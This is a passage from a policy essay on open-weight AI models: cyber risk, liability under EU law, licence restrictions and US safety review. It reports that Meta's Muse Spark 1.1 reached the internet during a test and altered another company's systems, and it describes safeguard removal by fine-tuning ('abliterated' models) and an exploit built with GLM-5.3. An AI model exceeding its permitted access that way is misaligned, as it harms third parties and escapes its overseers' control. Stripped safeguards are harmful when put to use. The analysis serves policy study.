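Hugging Face's experience is the best evidence that it can. Defenders had a legitimate and urgent need, and the closed model they tried first was useless to them. The security researcher Saxe adds in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the restriction on Mythos was misplaced, because it kept the model from most defenders while criminals could download GLM-5.2. That argument supports giving more defenders access to the best closed models more clearly than it supports publishing the weights.

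Saxe also worries that private use will help criminals. Cybercrime involves many people, including some who sell stolen passwords and others who launder payments. A model that criminals run themselves, where no provider can watch them, could help with many of these jobs and manage most stages of a break-in. Defenders also benefit from private use, as Hugging Face did, but they usually have lawful alternatives, while a criminal whose account keeps being closed has fewer options.

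The balance also depends on who is defending. When attackers and defenders have the same AI model, a company that updates its own servers every day benefits, because it can use the model to find and fix a flaw on the same day. A hospital with old machines is worse off, because it may learn about the flaw at the same time but be unable to install the patch for months, while an attacker uses the model to turn the patch into an exploit.

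Another argument for openness does not depend on this balance. Elizabeth Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute, said in October that the clearest case for open models was to prevent a great concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). She had led the 2023 study that recommended withholding some later models. The two views are compatible, because a model may be dangerous to publish and also dangerous to leave with a few companies.

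### Lambert and the missing attacks

On 6 October Lambert argued that events had not borne out the warnings. GLM-5.3 had reached the level that made Mythos Preview seem frightening, and more than a month after its weights came out there was little public sign of harm. Blanco (2026) noted the next day in *GLM-5.3* that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert also suggested that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected that there would have been more attacks, but that the danger would have grown faster rather than changed suddenly.

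Lambert represented the predictions of disaster fairly. In April Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast about global problems, had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Mythos. Lambert's observation that no disaster was visible is evidence against the most alarming forecasts. His other observation, that no attacks had been traced to GLM-5.3, is much weaker evidence. A downloaded model sends no records to its developer, and an exploit does not usually reveal which model wrote it, so investigators would struggle to trace such attacks even if they were common. In August researchers at the security company Dream had reported that somebody used open-source AI agents to attack Taiwan's government. But an agent program can run on an open or a closed model, so the report did not identify open weights as the cause.

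Later in October, software makers disclosed so many critical flaws, including some in GitLab and the web language PHP, that people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert (2026) returned to the subject on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by his earlier view but admitted he was nervous about it and no longer thought "fine" was the right word. He expected an expensive and difficult change in how the industry maintains software, but thought people would manage it.

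He illustrated the remaining obstacles with an experiment by Epoch AI. Its staff used GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of any visitor using Firefox. A criminal would still have to bring victims to the page and avoid being caught, but building the exploit used to be among the hardest parts of such a crime.

Each disclosure means that somebody found a flaw, often a defender using the same AI tools, so the disclosures do not show how many attacks took place. A rising number is partly a sign that flaws are being repaired. Large thefts also do not necessarily involve open models. After hackers stole billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that month, the exchange investigated and described months of preparation, sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool, according to a Futurism report.

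### The British and American warnings

The first official evidence of a broad increase came on 24 November. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, and the reported rise weakens Lambert's claim that little had changed.

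The warning also attributes part of the rise to resold access to closed models, whose developers can find and close the accounts involved. It does not separate the attacks by source, so it cannot show how many would have happened without open weights. Criminals also got better agent software over the same months, which would have made either kind of model more useful to them.

The centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This is closer to the acceleration Lambert described than to the disaster Wiblin described. It also supports the predictions that attackers would mostly exploit old weaknesses that people had neglected to fix. Familiar attacks can still cause harm, though, and cheaper ones reach small organisations that attackers previously thought weren't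 worth the effort.

On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). This is the more worrying of the two warnings because power and water companies are among the organisations that find it hardest to install patches quickly. The warning is good evidence that AI is helping attackers, but it is very little evidence of how much of that help comes from downloadable weights, because "AI-enabled" covers attacks with closed models as well as open ones.

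## Who answers for harm, from licence disclaimers to the EU rules of 2026

If someone uses an AI model to attack a power company, and the company cannot tell which model it was, it has no developer to sue. Even if it finds out, and the model was a free download, the developer probably promised nothing in the licence. Open-source programmers have released software on those terms for decades. EU laws adopted since 2024 let volunteers keep them, but give businesses duties they cannot disclaim.

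### Why users put up with "as is"

The GPL provides Linux "as is" and leaves users with "the entire risk" of poor quality. The MIT licence, which Z.ai chose for GLM-5.2, also rules out claims for damages. Without such a clause, a programmer who gave away a network driver could be sued by a factory she had never heard of. She earns nothing from the factory's use of her code, so she has no income from it to pay for insurance.

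Most users could accept licence disclaimers because somebody else in the supply chain was responsible to them. A bank that got Linux from Red Hat had a support contract, and a family whose router ran Linux could return a faulty one to the shop. These sellers chose which code to include, could test it first, and could raise their prices to cover the risk. The arrangement worked less well for people who had bought nothing. The Canadians whose social insurance numbers leaked through Heartbleed had no contract with OpenSSL and could only complain to the tax agency that had chosen the software.

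### Light duties for open-source stewards

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires this division of responsibility. From 11 December 2027, companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU must deliver them without known exploitable flaws and fix new flaws without delay. They generally have to support a product for at least five years, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Companies that break the main rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

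The original draft of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act could have made open-source developers liable for flaws in other companies' products. TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU’s Cyber Resilience Act* credits a group of foundations with helping to revise it. The final version does not cover developers who make no money from their software or people who contribute code to somebody else's project. Selling technical support at a profit counts as commercial activity, but accepting a company's money for development does not by itself. IBM's spending on kernel programmers would therefore not make Linux a commercial product.

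The Act has a separate category, "open-source software stewards", for organisations that give lasting support to free software meant for commercial use. According to BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act’s obligations for open source software*, the definition is broad enough to cover the Linux Foundation. A steward has to write a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, if it helps develop the software, report flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The authorities cannot fine a steward for failing to do so.

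Maintainers may benefit more from a rule for manufacturers that build free components into their products. A manufacturer has to check each component, for example its update history and known flaws. If it finds a new flaw, it has to tell the maintainer, fix the flaw in its own product and, where appropriate, share the fix. Stenberg's curl team receives hundreds of reports that rarely include a fix, so shared fixes could save it some work.

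The Act does little about the misuse of AI, though. Its rules protect products from intruders, and a model can write an exploit for its owner without any intrusion. It is also unclear how the exemption for free software applies to open-weight models, because the Act defines free software by its openly shared source code, and specialists do not agree on what a model's source code is.

### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

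Under the Cyber Resilience Act, authorities can punish a manufacturer, but injured people need another law to get compensation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, covers products first supplied in the EU after 8 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers, according to a recital reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes defect or causation excessively difficult to prove, a claimant who shows that it is likely can ask the court to presume it. An "as is" clause is no defence, because a contract cannot exclude this liability.

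Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage, including physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. The power company would have to rely on other laws.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that gives a program away as part of its business is not exempt. Marin, which belongs to a non-profit, would probably be exempt, while Meta and Z.ai probably would not be. A manufacturer that builds an exempt program into its product is liable for the program's faults. Red Hat and the Linux volunteers divided responsibility in much the same way, but by contract.

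Liability also depends on control. A manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product's release, unless the defect comes from software, or a lack of safety updates, still within its control. OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself, so it remains responsible for the service's condition. A developer that publishes weights gives up most of its control and may therefore avoid some liability, even though publishing is the riskier choice. However, "control" under the directive includes the ability to supply updates, so a court might decide that a developer still controls the unaltered copies of its model.

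### One altered model and four parties

Suppose an American company publishes a free model that writes text and makes pictures. The model has safeguards against making sexual images of real people. Someone using a pseudonym removes the safeguards by further training and uploads the modified version to a model-sharing site. A man in Ireland downloads it, makes sexual images of a colleague and posts them online. She develops depression and cannot work.

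| Party | Can she find them? | What they owe |
|---|---|---|
| User | Often, through the account that posted the images | Criminal penalties and damages under national law, if he has any money |
| Host | Yes | Removal of illegal material once it knows about it |
| Stranger | Only if the site has usable records | A manufacturer's duties if he supplied the model commercially; probably none if it was a hobby |
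| Developer | Yes | Duties to regulators; compensation only if a court finds that the model was defective when published |

The stranger did the most to make the harm possible, but he is the hardest to find and may be the least liable. The Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive both treat a person who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer only if he then supplies it in the course of business.

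He could also have duties under the EU's AI Act of 2024, which regulates general-purpose models such as this one. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat someone who alters a model as the provider of a new one if the alteration takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company trained a model with 30 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, the training took about

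6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations

so the threshold is 6 × 10²³. Training away the safeguards with 10 million tokens takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is some 330,000 times too little. The threshold makes sense for finding companies that have done much of a model's training, but it is useless for finding people who have made a model dangerous.

The American company does have duties under the AI Act, because it supplied the model in the EU. Providers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider is exempt from the documentation duty, but not the other two, if it publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's design and use.

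De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, complained that the term "free and open-source" was ambiguous in the EU AI Act's exemption. If it required open training data, Llama and DeepSeek's models would lose the exemption, and if it did not, dangerous models might avoid scrutiny. The later guidelines do not require open training data, but they exclude models from the exemption if their licences restrict use by the number of users, as Meta's does. Developers can still find it hard to tell which rules apply to them, as Hugging Face's guide *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* acknowledges.

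The exemption does not apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add models below that threshold because of their capabilities. Marin's largest model took about a quarter of that number of operations to train. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. De Gregorio points out that several of these measures, such as protecting the weights from theft, lose their purpose once the developer has published the weights. For an open-weight model, nearly all the benefit of these measures has to come from tests before release.

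The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities started enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Fines go to the authorities, not to the injured woman, but a breach could help her in court, because a court must presume a product defective if it violates mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered.

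Otherwise she would have to argue that safeguards anyone can easily remove were defective from the start. The company would reply that its model was safe until the stranger altered it. Courts have not yet decided such a case under the new directive. A company that had tested how easily outsiders could remove the safeguards would be in a better position than one that had not. If every claim fails, the directive allows but does not require governments to set up special funds to compensate victims.

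The host faces the least risk under product law. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, storing software in an open repository does not by itself count as supplying it. The Product Liability Directive makes a distributor liable if it cannot name the manufacturer or its own supplier within a month. The same rule covers some online marketplaces, but probably not a site that stores free files for hobbyists. The woman could get the images removed from a social network far more easily than the model removed from the host, because the weights are much less clearly illegal than the images.

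### The nudification ban

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of real people without their explicit consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) reports that legislators added the ban through an amendment to the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for a small company.

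Michael McNamara, one of the members of the European Parliament responsible for the amendment, called it "an outright ban" in the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement. The text, which Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reproduces, is more conditional. A provider breaks the rule in either of two situations:

- Making such images is the system's intended purpose.
- The system's design makes such images "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and it lacks adequate safeguards.

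A person or organisation that uses the system breaks the rule only by using it for this purpose.

An app that undresses people in photographs clearly falls under the ban, even if it is free and open source. A company that offers a general image generator on its website must have safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) mentions two, safe prompt design and abuse detection. But these safeguards do little to prevent misuse of weights that people run on their own computers.

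It is also unclear whether the ban applies to someone who publishes only a model's weights. The ban covers AI systems, which the AI Act distinguishes from the models inside them. The developer in the example could argue that it published only a model, and that removing the safeguards was a significant technical modification. The second argument gets weaker as modifications get easier. Users can add a small file to some image generators to produce pictures that the original would not, and regulators will have to decide whether a change that requires only a one-minute download is "significant". The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

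The man who made the images may also escape the ban, because the AI Act's duties for users exclude purely personal, non-professional activity. His case falls under national criminal law. The ban is therefore most useful against businesses that turn open models into easy-to-use services for people like him.

### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Some developers have tried to prohibit misuse in their licences instead. BLOOM's licence lists forbidden uses, including exploiting children and interpreting medical results, and anyone who passes on the model or an altered version must impose the same restrictions. It also reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, though this is impossible for a copy on a disconnected computer. Llama's licence includes a similar list, and Meta can end a violator's permission and require them to delete the model.

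The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* cites the alleged military use of Llama in China as evidence that licence terms offer little practical security once the weights are public. Meta called the use unauthorised but could not stop it. No developer is widely known to have won a judgment against someone for using an open-weight model harmfully.

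Harald Welte's success against Sitecom in 2004 shows that free licences can be enforceable. But Sitecom sold routers in shops, so Welte could buy one, examine its software and find the company's address. It is harder to enforce a model's licence against a fraudster, who doesn't disclose which model wrote his emails. Welte also had an undisputed copyright in code he had written himself. It is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, since the numbers are set by a training program rather than a person. If it does not, the licence is only a contract, which may not bind a user who got his copy from a third party.

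Restrictions can still influence companies that have lawyers and care about their reputations, and a host can cite them when it removes an altered model. These benefits are modest, and the restrictions expose lawful users to the legal uncertainty that the Open Source Definition was meant to avoid.

### The American safety review

The United States has no federal law like the EU's, only the voluntary safety review. That review apparently leaves out open-weight models, and officials have revealed little about it. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exclusion partly to a successful campaign by Nvidia and a new lobby group, the Little Tech Association, against proposed restrictions on Chinese models. He agrees with them that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but sees no reason to exempt those models from testing.

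His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test, a testing company's mistake let version 1.1, a closed model, reach the internet, where it altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. Under the reported exclusion, publication would exempt version 1.2 from review, even though any fault would then be harder for Meta to correct.

Reviewers can test an altered copy of an open model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This answers opponents who say that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy's answer, that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, is weaker because the provider can cut off customers who do this.

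De Gregorio objects to laws that would require developers to take "reasonable care" against critical risks, as a failed 2024 Californian bill would have. He thinks such laws unfairly burden open-weight developers, who cannot see or control how people use their models. He suggests a safe harbour, or protection from liability, for developers who test their models carefully and publish the results. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) also proposes a safe harbour for open weights.

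Developers' lack of control over a released model is a good reason not to blame them for everything that strangers do with it. But they chose to give up that control, and could have tested the model first. A safe harbour that protects only developers who run such tests would be fair, and would reward the few who already do. People harmed by a well-tested model would then get no compensation from its developer, though lawmakers could create a fund for them.

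### Duties for hosts and deployers

Regulation can target the companies that give people access to models, as well as developers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that these companies are often in the best position to act against misuse. This is true of a company that runs an open-weight model for paying customers. It has much the same controls as the developer of a closed model, so it can take the role that Red Hat took for Linux. The argument fails when people run the model on their own computers, because no such company is involved.

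Hosts of downloadable models could do more than the law now requires. Hugging Face could easily find the thousands of "abliterated" models that the Centre for Future Generations mentions, since their makers usually advertise the missing safeguards in the name. But some users have good reasons to want them, and Hugging Face's own staff needed a model that would not refuse to read an attacker's commands. A duty to remove versions made for sexual abuse, and to record who uploads altered models, would burden lawful users much less than a duty to remove every altered model. Recording uploaders' names would serve the same purpose as Linux's sign-off rule.

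Other businesses are involved in sexual images. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to sexual deepfakes, including about one in six of the women. Eight women appeared in manipulated images that were still online. A more useful finding for regulators is that 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a member's portrait or biography beside a link to an AI tool that makes such images.

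These pages bring customers to a service that needs a web host, a domain name and usually a way to take payments. Shultz and colleagues would require all of these suppliers, and app stores, to check whom they serve. They also want the nudification ban to cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models. EU law currently puts its strictest duties on the largest platforms, but most of the harm occurs on small sites, many of them outside Europe. A payment company can cut off such a site even when the police cannot reach its owner. These measures would not stop a skilled user with his own copy of an image generator, but the gateway pages suggest that many users depend on someone else's service.

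### Could a government enforce a ban?

MacCarthy accepts that a safety review needs the power to ban a model that fails. He quotes the usual objection from the AI reporter Tony Peng: people share published weights around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on the computers of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

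A ban that cloud companies enforced would be a serious obstacle to criminals who want to run the largest open-weight models, because few of them own the necessary hardware. It would barely affect an image generator that runs on a laptop.

MacCarthy compares the problem with gun control, copyright infringement and child abuse images. The last two are closer comparisons, because the police can take a gun away, whereas anyone can copy a file without the original owner losing it. Governments have outlawed both, and determined people still find the material, but the laws are worth having because they reduce casual use and let the authorities prosecute people and remove copies. A ban on a dangerous model would probably have the same effects. That would be valuable against common crimes such as fraud, where fewer offenders means fewer victims, but much less reassuring about biological weapons, where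 one determined person could cause enormous harm.

An American ban could also face a constitutional challenge. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People cannot read weights the way they read source code, so the same reasoning might not apply. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the question open and recommends that any licensing system for weights include free-speech protections either way. A rule against running a dangerous model on a cloud service would probably be easier to defend than a rule against publishing one.

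MacCarthy wants the government to make safety tests a condition of foreign models' access to the American market. This would give Chinese developers a reason to accept the tests, since American companies are valuable customers even for a developer that gives its weights away. He also hopes that China and the United States will cooperate against dangerous models as they already do against child abuse networks. A Chinese rule that required tests before publication would achieve more than any American ban after it, because the rule would apply while the developer still had the only copy.
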